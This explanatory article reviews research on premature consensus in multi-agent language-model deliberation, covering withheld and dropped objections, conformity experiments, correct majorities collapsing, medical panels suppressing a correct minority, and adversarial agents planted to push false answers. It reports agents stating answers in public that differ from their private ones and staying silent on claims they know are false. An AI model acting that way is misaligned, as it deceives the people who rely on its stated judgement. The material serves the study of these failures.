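# Premature consensus and suppressed objections in multi-agent language-model deliberation

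## What is premature consensus, and how do language-model agents deliberate?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it a role, some information and a task, and they often set several agents to work on the same problem, such as a diagnosis, a legal question or the approval of a plan. In a deliberation, the agents exchange messages over rounds before a joint decision is recorded. In each round, every agent reads the others' last messages and answers again.

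Consensus means that all agents state the same answer. If that answer is incorrect, they have reached a wrong consensus. An agent may also state the shared answer to the group but give a different one when a researcher asks it alone. Premature consensus is agreement that comes before the agents have examined the available evidence, objections and requirements. It can still be correct by luck, and agents can reach a wrong consensus even after a thorough discussion.

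### The steps of a deliberation

Much of current practice goes back to multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They ran copies of one early ChatGPT model, usually three copies for two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a majority vote among separate answers, and 81.8% for debate. They also found the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Most debates ended in a single answer, but some of those answers were wrong, and the agents still affirmed them confidently.

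*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple deliberation procedure. In round zero, each of five agents answers alone, using a shared briefing and a few private notes. These are the only answers not influenced by the other agents. A program then copies each agent's public answer into the other agents' prompts, along with any private notes the agents have disclosed. Each agent can disclose at most one note per round. The agents then answer again, and each may keep or change its answer. After three such rounds, the most common answer becomes the team's decision.

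Many designs test for agreement after each round, but they do so in different ways. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had each agent indicate whether it agreed with the previous message. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared the final answers. For the same 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, Shao got rates of full consensus from 24% to 57%, depending largely on how members who never spoke were counted.

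Deliberation also depends on which earlier messages agents can still read in late rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues' agents kept messages from at most two turns back, to save space in the prompt, so a point that nobody repeated dropped out of the discussion. Du and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in long debates, where their models attended mostly to the latest messages. For larger groups, the researchers replaced the individual messages with a summary. This improved performance in their tests, but a summary can also omit a point.

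### What ends the discussion

A stopping rule is the condition under which a procedure ends discussion and records a decision. The simplest is a round limit, as in the original debates. Another is a required level of agreement. Kaesberg and colleagues tested three levels: more than half of the agents, more than 66%, and all of them. Their groups had three agents, so the first two levels, taken literally, both required two agents to agree.

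With voting, by contrast, several answers can remain under consideration until the end. In the same experiments, the agents began voting after the third turn and went another round if there was a tie. Depending on the voting method, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved any number of them. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved every answer. Discussions ended after five turns if the agents still had not reached a decision.

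A moderator can also end the discussion by reading it and making a ruling. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares such judge protocols with voting and consensus. A discussion can also end when agents have nothing more to add. Shao halted runs when consensus had settled or when every agent passed its turn. Some of these endings involve a closure signal, which is anything that shows agents the discussion is ending, such as a tally of agreement or a call for a final vote.

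### Three ways for a point to go missing

In an invented example, a hospital wants to move its booking system to a new supplier, and three agents must approve or reject the plan. Under the plan, the system goes offline for twelve hours one Sunday, and a month later the supplier deletes the old database. The project agent has the budget and timetable, and the systems agent has the technical details. Only the clinic agent has a note saying that the clinics cannot work without bookings for more than four hours. The hospital must also keep its booking records for eight years, but that rule is not in any agent's prompt and no agent thinks of it. After two rounds, all three agents state "approve", and the decision is recorded as unanimous.

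The downtime limit may have been lost through a withheld objection, which is a disagreement that an agent gives in private but does not state to the group. In that case, the clinic agent read two approvals and also stated "approve", but answers "reject, the outage is too long" when a researcher asks it alone. The limit may instead have been lost through a dropped objection, where the clinic agent stated the limit in the first round, the systems agent replied that Sundays are quiet, and neither the second round nor the record mentions downtime again.

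An unconsidered requirement is a condition that the decision must meet but that no agent has raised. Record retention is one, and the downtime limit could become another. An agent "knows" a fact here only in the sense that the fact is in its prompt, so the clinic agent might never connect its note with the twelve-hour outage, in public or in private.

| Omission | In the group's messages | In the agent's private answer | How a researcher can find it |
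|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld objection | Absent | Present | Ask each agent alone |
| Dropped objection | Present early, then absent | Present or absent | Compare early messages with later ones and with the record |
| Unconsidered requirement | Absent | Absent | Compare the decision with a list from outside the group |

Final accuracy does not distinguish these cases. If the answer key for the booking plan is "reject", the group scores zero whether the clinic agent kept quiet, spoke and was ignored, or missed the point. But if the people who wrote the key also overlooked record retention and had no downtime limit in mind, the key is "approve" and the group gets full marks despite the omission.

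Withheld and dropped objections need different fixes. Asking agents privately would bring out objections they had withheld, but it would not keep stated objections from being dropped from the record. A search of the transcript would find the dropped objections but not the withheld ones.

### What research on human groups contributes

Psychologists have long studied the gap between what group members say and what they think. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one person in each group were working with the experimenter, and they unanimously gave a wrong answer on twelve of the eighteen trials. The 123 students who faced such a majority erred on 36.8% of those trials, compared with less than 1% for students who judged the lines alone and in writing.

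Most of the answers were correct despite the majority, and about a quarter of the students never gave way, though the results are known for showing that people follow the crowd. A review of 20 textbooks by Griggs, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, found that sixteen of the books mentioned the 75% of participants who went along with the majority at least once, and none mentioned the 95% who defied it at least once.

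Because the students answered aloud, the error count alone does not show whether those who gave the group's answer had come to believe it (private acceptance) or still disagreed (public compliance).

Mansuri and colleagues measured a version of this distinction in language models. In every round, they asked each agent the same question again in a separate call and told it that no other agent would see the reply. An agent has an opportunity to dissent when its last private answer differs from the majority answer it can see. The withholding rate is the share of these opportunities in which the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own. The internalization rate is the share of withholding cases in which the agent's new private answer also matches the majority's.

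Mansuri and colleagues give two cautions about these measures. First, the public and private answers come from separate calls on the same input, so a match does not show that stating the answer changed the agent's view. Second, a private answer is what the model produces when promised privacy, and it does not guarantee anything about what the model believes.

A group can fail to use information its members hold even without pressure to conform. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member saw only two of A's good points, a different two for each, so the group still had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A,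 although all participants had heard that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

This design is a hidden profile, a task whose right answer appears only when the group pools facts held by single members. Stasser and Titus attributed the failure to which facts get mentioned in the discussion. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows, because any of the four can mention it. People also mostly bring up facts that favour the candidate they already prefer. In the groups with a consistent bias towards candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it.

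Sharing more facts may still not change a group's decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave a hidden profile to 281 groups of five people and assigned some of them a facilitator, either a person or a language model. The language-model facilitator increased how much information members shared, but neither kind of facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. The clinic agent could likewise state its downtime limit in full without affecting the outcome.

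The best-known name for the general worry is groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972. In his account, members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. The evidence for this account is thin. Ramon Aldag pointed out in *The Psychologist* that Janis relied on case studies and did not write about experiments or surveys. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

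Reviewers drew opposite conclusions from this record. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reappraised the theory and offered a different model of group decisions. Five years later, two papers in the same journal issue disagreed about groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) credited it with considerable value as a source of ideas and a small but growing body of evidence, while *Organizational Tonypandy* (Fuller and Aldag, 1998) called it an unfortunate episode in the study of group problem solving. For language models, then, groupthink is a useful label, but the experiments on conformity and hidden profiles are a better guide because they measured how often people missed a known right answer.

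### When early agreement is no fault

Agents may agree at once because the answer is obvious. Du and colleagues found that copies of a model tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain, and that when all the copies gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. Agreement at round zero is therefore some evidence of the model's confidence in an answer. It is weaker evidence that the answer is complete, because copies of one model can share a blind spot. For example, three agents that all overlook record retention will approve the booking plan independently and unanimously.

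Discussion also costs money. With five agents, the three-round procedure of Mansuri and colleagues takes 20 model calls, not counting any private questions, while a vote on the first answers takes five. Kaesberg and colleagues reported that consensus rules reached a decision in 1.42 rounds on average and voting rules in 3.38, largely because their agents could not vote before the third turn. As the researchers lengthened the discussion before the vote, accuracy on one set of reasoning questions drifted slightly downwards, apart from a jump at the tenth and last round.

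Requiring agreement can even help a group avoid mistakes. In the same experiments, run mostly on a small Llama 3 model, consensus rules did better than voting by 2.8% on knowledge tests, and also did better on reading questions with no answer in the text. Kaesberg and colleagues suggested that repeated checking by several agents catches individual errors. Voting did better by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, perhaps because it preserves several lines of reasoning.

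Model size also seems to matter. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in tests on legal reasoning, consensus generally beat voting for models with 30 billion parameters or more, but voting was clearly better for models of about 8 billion. It attributes the smaller models' result to premature convergence, since they often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning uncritically, even when it was badly flawed.

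## How often do groups of agents agree too early?

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, counted cases of premature consensus among failed discussions. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight sets of test questions covering medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, coding and questions that require combining several facts. Most teams had three, five or seven agents. In most of the non-coding tasks, the agents first answered separately and then discussed their answers, as is usual, for at most five rounds in all. They could also see each other's stated confidence. The discussion stopped as soon as all agents agreed, and if they never did, a moderator picked the answer.

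Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers kept only the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round, because they wanted to study errors that arise through discussion. The 332 they excluded ended after the first answers. Where the procedure stopped once the agents agreed, the agents in these excluded runs had all given the same wrong answer before reading each other's answers, which is arguably the earliest kind of premature consensus.

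### Labelling the failures

GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the log of each failed discussion, summarised what had gone wrong and proposed several tags with evidence for each. The researchers, with help from models, then merged the tags into a fixed set of error labels. A discussion could have several labels. "Premature consensus" means that agents settled too soon, or followed the majority, without independently checking the answer.

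As a check, three annotators then read each discussion in a sample of 200 failures and described the errors in their own words before they saw the scheme. The scheme had a detailed label for 93.4% of the errors they described. When the annotators applied the scheme themselves, their detailed labels overlapped by 0.73, where 1 means identical sets. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 against the annotators' agreed version; F1 penalises both missed and false labels. These scores pool all the labels, and the annotators, like the model, knew they were looking at failures.

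Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 1,913 of the 3,211 failed discussions, or 59.6%. They divided it into four sub-types:

| Sub-type of premature consensus | Failed discussions |
|---|---|
| Agents agree because others agree, and nobody checks | 1,053 |
| An early answer or a dominant agent fixes the course of the discussion | 571 |
| Agents stop despite missing evidence or unfinished checks | 367 |
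| Apparent agreement hides a conflict that the group never resolved | 153 |

The counts add up to more than 1,913 because some discussions belong to several sub-types. Hidden conflicts are similar to dropped objections, and discussions that stopped with evidence missing could include some where a requirement was not considered. Together these two sub-types cover at most 520 discussions, or 16% of the failures. Most of the counted discussions are therefore cases of unchecked agreement, and that label does not show that anything specific was missing from the discussion. The count could not include withheld objections because the agents gave no private answers after the discussion began.

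### Early agreement in discussions that ended well

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 discussions that reached the right answer, to find out whether successful groups make the same errors. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of these successful discussions, compared with 71% of failed ones.

The 71% is higher than the 59.6% above because it comes from a different set of failures. The 500 successes included no coding tasks, so the researchers dropped the coding failures too, leaving 2,277 failures. They then weighted those failures to match the mix of question sets among the successes. Consensus errors were especially frequent in question-answering tasks, so leaving out the coding runs raises the share.

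The gap between 71% and 20% is harder to interpret because the model labelled the two groups under different instructions. For failures, the model was told that the discussion had failed and was asked why. For successes, it was not told the outcome and could answer that there were no errors. Being told that a group was wrong could make the model more likely to label its agreement premature. Communication errors, another category, were more common in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%), which the researchers attribute to the change of prompt. They therefore advise interpreting only large gaps.

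The same paper also reports a better-controlled comparison of 152 pairs of discussions, each pair with one right and one wrong discussion of the same question. A model that was not shown the outcomes labelled 134 of the 304 discussions as premature consensus, and these were split nearly evenly between right and wrong ones. This set also differs from the larger one in including coding tasks and using a different labelling model and a more explicit definition. The labels are noisy, since two labelling runs agreed on only 81.2% of the discussions, but noise is unlikely to hide a gap as wide as 71% to 20%. The matched pairs suggest that much of that gap comes from harder questions or from showing the labeller the outcome, and they give little support to the idea that hasty agreement is what separates failed discussions from successful ones.

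Runs that ended in agreement after one round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer runs. The agents' confidence is a poor guide to which agreements to trust. On a 100-point scale, it rose by about 10 points in discussions that reached a wrong answer and by about 6 in those that reached a right one, and it ended near 90 in both.

### Evidence, team size and roles

Some of the results in Pitre and colleagues are stronger evidence about causes, because they come from running the same questions in set-ups that differed in only one respect. Letting agents use retrieved passages as evidence had the largest effect, lowering the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

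Recorded cases of premature consensus also fell, but the researchers counted them only in failed discussions, so halving the number of failures would lower the count even if the agents agreed just as hastily as before. Among failed discussions, those with tools had a higher proportion of consensus errors than those without.

Changing the team's size, supervision or roles made less difference, and none of these changes significantly altered the rate of premature consensus. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures overall. Reasoning errors became rarer, but larger teams more often overrode a correct minority or failed to recover after an agent had declined to answer. Adding a supervising agent reduced switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce failures overall. Assigning roles such as "skeptic" or "verifier" had no detectable effect. Because the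 results were corrected for 252 statistical tests, small effects could have gone undetected.

### The first exchange

Errors in the failed discussions peaked when agents first read each other's answers. Individual reasoning mistakes were more common before this exchange. Consensus errors increased after it, and in later rounds the typical problem was that the group failed to correct itself.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, found a similar pattern without relying on a model's judgement. Three copies of one model answered a multiple-choice question alone and then discussed it for three rounds. A program read off the answers and compared the majority before and after the discussion. The researchers called it a collapse when a correct majority became wrong, and a correction when a wrong majority became correct.

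Of 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, 253 (3.7%) collapsed. Of these collapses, 149 (58.9%) began in the first exchange, 47 in the second and 57 in the third. Collapse is narrower than premature consensus because it requires the group to start with a correct majority and lose it, so a group that starts out wrong and stays wrong does not count.

Final accuracy can hide these changes. In one set of 200 questions, discussion among a panel of GLM-4.6 agents turned six correct majorities wrong and five wrong ones right, so accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

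The share of initially correct majorities that collapsed varied greatly between models, from zero for the DeepSeek model and 2.15% for Anthropic's to an average of 25.13% for six Qwen models. How often a model changed its answers did not fully explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost correct majorities about four times as often. Three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B) accounted for 248 of the 253 collapses whose timing Li and colleagues tracked, so the finding about the first exchange applies mostly to small models.

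Stronger reasoning reduced collapses but did not eliminate them. In a follow-up, the researchers ran models that reason at length before they answer. All eleven set-ups still had both collapses and corrections. When one of these models, gpt-oss-20b, used more reasoning effort, collapses fell from 43 of 1,384 correct majorities to 33 of 1,491, and corrections fell from 78 of 488 wrong majorities to 49 of 402.

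Li and colleagues tested a rule that keeps the group's first majority answer and ignores the discussion. On 6,525 of the saved debates, it would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.48 percentage points. A rule that applied only when the majority changed in the first exchange did better on another set of debates, where collapses were common, preventing 74 collapses and losing 56 corrections.

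Pitre and colleagues also found that discussion corrected wrong majorities more often than it overturned right ones. In the six non-coding question sets, a wrong initial majority led to a right final answer in 20.7% of runs, and a right majority led to a wrong answer in 3.6%. The most common outcome, at 40.6%, was a wrong majority that stayed wrong. An agent that was right while the majority was wrong brought the group to the right answer in 7.9% of runs with three agents, but in only 2.5% with seven. The share of runs in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4% with three agents to 17.7% with seven.

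### Comparison with human groups

A high rate of agreement is easier to judge next to the rate for people doing the same task. Shao made this comparison using a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers. Only 11% of the human participants chose correctly before they talked to their group.

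For each person in a human group, Shao created an agent that started from that person's initial answer. In the main version, Shao instructed each agent to defend this answer and restated the answer in its instructions at every turn. Without a starting answer, the model would have solved the puzzle. The agents ran on one DeepSeek model, in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode that works at length before answering.

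Of the 45 human groups in which every person posted a message, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this subset only after seeing the results, because many people in the other groups never spoke. But a second method, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

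Shao then varied the procedure for all 100 groups. The table gives the share of groups that reached full consensus and, in brackets, the share that agreed on a wrong answer.

| Version of the procedure | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 86.0% (32.0%) | 96.0% (12.0%) |
| No early stopping | 87.0% (32.0%) | 100.0% (11.7%) |
| Cards with neutral words instead of letters and numbers | 80.0% (43.3%) | 98.7% (74.0%) |
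| No early stopping, and agents cannot see each other's messages | 31.0% (4.7%) | 91.0% (0%) |

In chat mode, letting agents read each other's messages raised full consensus from 31% to 87% and wrong consensus from 4.7% to 32%. Nothing else differed between the two versions, so access to the messages caused the increase, though this was tested with only one model and one puzzle. Ending discussions once agents agreed did not cause the high rates, which hardly changed when discussions ran to a fixed length.

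In reasoning mode, the agents mostly agreed without contact because each found the right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the agents still agreed almost every time, but usually on a wrong answer. Shao did not run this version with messages hidden, so it is unclear whether discussion spread the error or each agent would have made it alone.

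Groups that agree more than people do can also perform better. On the original puzzle, discussion raised the share of individuals with the right answer from 11% to 33% among people, but to 58% among the chat agents and 85% among the reasoning agents. The comparison shows that the agents are poor stand-ins for human groups, but not that each additional agreement was premature.

Whether agents agree too much may also depend on the task. In a second, much smaller study, Shao used agents to replay a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups. The question has no correct answer, and the agents converged less than the students had. Students with and without experience of job hunting began with different opinions, and discussion closed most of the gap between them. In two of three versions of the simulation, the agents closed only about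 a third as much of the gap as the students had. In the third, which reminded agents of their starting opinions at every turn, they closed 64% as much. Because the study had so few participants and a single run per version, Shao treats it as descriptive and draws no general conclusion.

### False consensus in medical systems

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six medical systems in which agents play specialists who discuss a case. In a typical design, each "doctor" agent gives an opinion, a coordinating agent combines the opinions into a report, and the doctors review it. This repeats until they agree or reach a limit. The researchers ran all six systems on questions from six medical datasets, half of which include images, and used four models for each type of question, for a total of 14,400 cases.

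A model first described the errors in 720 logs, and two clinical experts merged its descriptions into ten types of failure. A second model, Gemini-3-Flash, then read the discussion at fixed points without taking part and judged whether each of these failures had occurred.

The most common failure was repetition. In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view instead of going back to the evidence. One repetition was enough to count a case, which raises the figure, but the rate for single checks was still 86.89%. In 28.76% of cases, the system accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it, as when a coordinating agent followed "Radiology" against two other specialists without checking the scan. In 5.11% of cases, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority. In one of these, the radiology agent recognised enlarged ventricles in a brain image, but the final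 answer followed the two agents that had called them normal.

Some unanimous answers also concealed a disagreement. In one case, three specialists chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The coordinating agent described this as a difference in terminology. Zhu and colleagues found that 5.48% of cases had a contradiction of this kind that was still unresolved in the final decision.

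Failure rates were much higher in later rounds. The systems suppressed a correct minority in about 4% of checks in the first round, and in between 17% and 19% in the second and third. More discussion may have made the systems worse at handling dissent. The increase may also be a selection effect, because several of the systems continue only while the agents disagree, so their later rounds contain the cases that were difficult to settle.

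The auditor's errors also affect these figures. Three medical experts reviewed 400 of its judgements. A majority rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found six failures among the 200 cases it had cleared. The auditor was therefore somewhat too quick to report a failure, which matters most for the labels it applied most often. In a quarter of the cases, it also ran on the same model as the agents. The audit gives good reason not to treat a unanimous medical answer as a set of independent opinions, but its percentages are approximate.

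### Detecting hasty agreement from the pattern of answers

Pitre and colleagues trained a model on the 304 matched discussions to predict whether premature consensus would begin in the next round. The model used 40 features of the answers so far, such as the size of the majority, how many agents had just changed their minds and how confident the agents said they were. It did not use the text of the messages. The researchers always tested it on a pair of discussions it had not seen.

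In their introduction, they claim "very high recall" for such warnings. Recall is the share of affected discussions that the system catches in time, and their results table gives 0.69 for premature consensus, so the model missed nearly a third of the cases. Its precision was 0.60, so two in five warnings were false. A simple rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed reached a recall of 0.97, but only because it warned about nearly every discussion.

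Overall, the model classified 66% of discussions correctly, a modest gain over the 56% for a system that never gives a warning. The researchers did not test whether acting on a warning improves the final answer. Premature consensus was about equally common in this set whether the discussion ended in a right or wrong answer, so even a perfect detector of it would be of little use for predicting mistakes.

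Another approach is to score the whole discussion after it ends. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) proposed measures for debates on questions with no answer key, in areas such as city planning and politics. They measured whether agents changed their views for stated reasons, whether they responded to each other, and whether one agent dominated. A fourth measure, called balance, is meant to detect premature convergence.

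To calculate balance, one takes each agent's position on a five-point scale and finds how widely the positions are spread (their standard deviation) in each round. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

balance = (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

Here C_total is the fall in spread over the debate, C_max is the largest fall in a single round, V is the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing, and T is the number of rounds. If the spread goes from 1.5 to 1.0, then to 0.5 and then to 0, the largest fall is a third of the total, so balance is 0.67. If the spread falls from 1.5 to 0 in one round and stays there, balance is about 0.

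The measure reflects how quickly a group agrees, regardless of why, so a group that agrees at once because one agent has pointed out a decisive fact also scores about 0. If no agent ever changes its position, the group scores 1, which is why the score is meaningful only alongside the other measures.

When the researchers instructed agents to converge early, balance fell by 76%, more than any other measure. They also asked people to choose the better of two debates. People chose the one with higher balance in 64% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the topic and the model. Consensus predicted their choice in only 51% to 57%, barely better than chance, so agreement is a weak sign of what people consider a good discussion. But they had been told to look for engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which are close to what the new measures capture, and this partly explains why those measures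 matched their choices.

The researchers also applied the measures to 100 MMLU-Pro questions, where they could check the answers. When the initial majority was wrong, debates that scored high on the measures reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates that scored low. Some correlation is expected, because several of the measures give higher scores when agents change their answers. A group that starts out wrong can recover only if some of its members do so. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Qwen model, all from 2024, and no comparable test has shown whether the difference persists with current models.

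## Do agents hold back objections, and when does that lock in a wrong answer?

Suppose the clinic agent in the hospital example first answers "reject", reads two approvals and then answers "approve". The other agents may have persuaded it. It may have gone along with them even though it would still answer "reject" in private. Or the change may be random, because language models pick their words partly by chance and can answer the same question differently when asked again. The agent is withholding an objection only in the second case, but all three cases look the same in the transcript.

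### How often agents change their answers without any influence

One way to estimate random change is to ask agents to think again without showing them any messages. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. It then focused on 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed, giving 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question. In each case, the agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. It saw either nothing from the other agents, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning.

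| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without seeing the others | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted another agent's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted another agent's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

More than a third of the agents changed their answers when they reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues therefore measured "strict conformity" only in the 3,277 cases where the agent had kept its answer when alone. In 29.3% of these cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers. Counting every agent that changed its answer after seeing the others' would have given 46.9%, but over half of those agents also changed when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer.

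The baseline rate of answer changes depends on the prompt's wording and the model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a request to "reconsider" changed 16.7% of answers, while a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8%. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer (47.8%) when it could see the other agents' answers, so those answers can also steady an unstable model. The 29.3% may still include some random changes, because an agent that keeps its answer once may change it the next time.

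Strict conformity can be reasonable, since the answers of four other agents are some evidence. Of the 960 agents that switched, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The researchers did not ask the agents privately afterwards, so the counts don't show how many were persuaded and how many just went along.

The 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning seem more likely to have been persuaded, but slightly more of them went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146). Hao and colleagues also took 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one other agent. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases when it was given alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but false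 argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to mislead. It adopted the wrong answer less often with the generic text than with the answer alone, but the false argument still misled it most often.

Much of what looks like deference to a group could be a response to repeated text. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) repeated a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Six openly available models abandoned a correct answer in 66.5% of cases, compared with 10.3% when the researchers simply asked again. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the rate, but simple labels naming a person did not reliably do so.

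### What agents answer in private

Asking an agent privately can show whether it was persuaded or is just going along with the group, but only if the researcher asks after the agent has read the group's messages. Comparing the agent's public answer with its answer from before the discussion shows whether the answer changed, but not whether the agent still disagrees.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should clear an unusual transfer. Each agent first chose alone whether to proceed, block or send the case for review. The agents then read comments, written in advance for the experiment, that hinted at a wrong decision without stating a vote. All nine models became less accurate, by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the worst affected model, the number of correct agents fell from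 at least three to at most one in 47.3% of the decisions.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues also asked the agents what the others had decided when alone. Depending on the model, the agents got the majority's decision wrong in 56% to 77% of cases, while random guessing among three options would be wrong in about 67%. This fits the researchers' idea that agents follow an apparent consensus that isn't real. But the comments may have persuaded the agents instead, and the experiment did not test which explanation is right.

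When the agents then saw what the others had decided alone, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 77.1%, almost exactly its starting level. This still does not settle whether the agents had held back objections or changed their minds, because three mostly correct decisions are useful evidence even for an agent that has truly changed its mind. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell slightly, from 59.8% to 56.1%. Neutral comments had already lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 57.2%, so almost any added text seems to make it less accurate.

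Agents' public behaviour can very often contradict their private views. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that agents conformed in public in 64% to 94% of cases, across eight models and 100 scenarios. But according to Ni and Zou's *Silent Dissent* (2026), the experiment assigned the agents private opinions that went against the group. The result shows that agents will hide a view they have been told to hold, which is weaker evidence that they hide objections they arrive at themselves.

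The gap can also run in the opposite direction. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for sixteen rounds. In some groups, one or three agents had instructions to keep arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers also privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer.

Without adversaries, only 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended up with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. Someone reading only the chat would have greatly underestimated how many agents had changed their answers.

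This result differs from the usual picture of conformity partly because the agents could ask a question or change the subject, whereas those in Mansuri and colleagues' procedure must publish an answer every round. The language model that labelled the chat messages may also have missed implicit endorsements. But the freedom to say nothing does not explain the whole difference, because Huang and colleagues found that agents privately holding the true answer contested the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, while agents holding the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3% of theirs.

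The 61.9% also means that agents left the claim unchallenged in nearly four out of ten turns, even though they knew it was false. They rarely endorsed it (2.3% of turns) and mostly ignored it or hedged. These are also withheld objections, but the withholding rate would miss most of them because it only counts cases where an agent states the majority's answer. In open conversation, agents may withhold objections more often by staying silent than by agreeing with the majority.

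A private answer could simply repeat what the agent has just read. To check this, Huang and colleagues asked the agents again, explicitly for their own view. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers, and the share with the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. The agents could also tell their own answer from the group's. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own.

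What an agent says in public may later affect its private answer. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that had the true answer before a round and spoke first, before anyone could influence them. After the round, 1.8% of those that had contested the false claim gave the false answer in private, compared with 27.8% of those that had endorsed it. The agents that endorsed the claim may already have been wavering, and the researchers say that only a controlled experiment could show whether endorsing it caused the change.

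### Reading a premise that nobody states

Asking an agent privately still relies on what it says. Ni and Zou tried to look at what the model computes while it gives in to the group. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

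The agent first completed the statement alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", as the majority did in Asch's experiment. As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou examined its activations, the internal numbers a model computes layer by layer. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a layer's activations which words the model is close to producing.

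Ni and Zou counted a hit when the true premise, an unstated country or city, ranked among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary of at least 128,000. The score is the hit rate for the true premise minus the hit rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the true premise appears no more often than the unrelated place, and 1 means the true premise always appears and the unrelated place never does. The table gives the share of agents that gave in and the score for those agents alone. Ni and Zou also ran a version where the agent could not see its own earlier answer.

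| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
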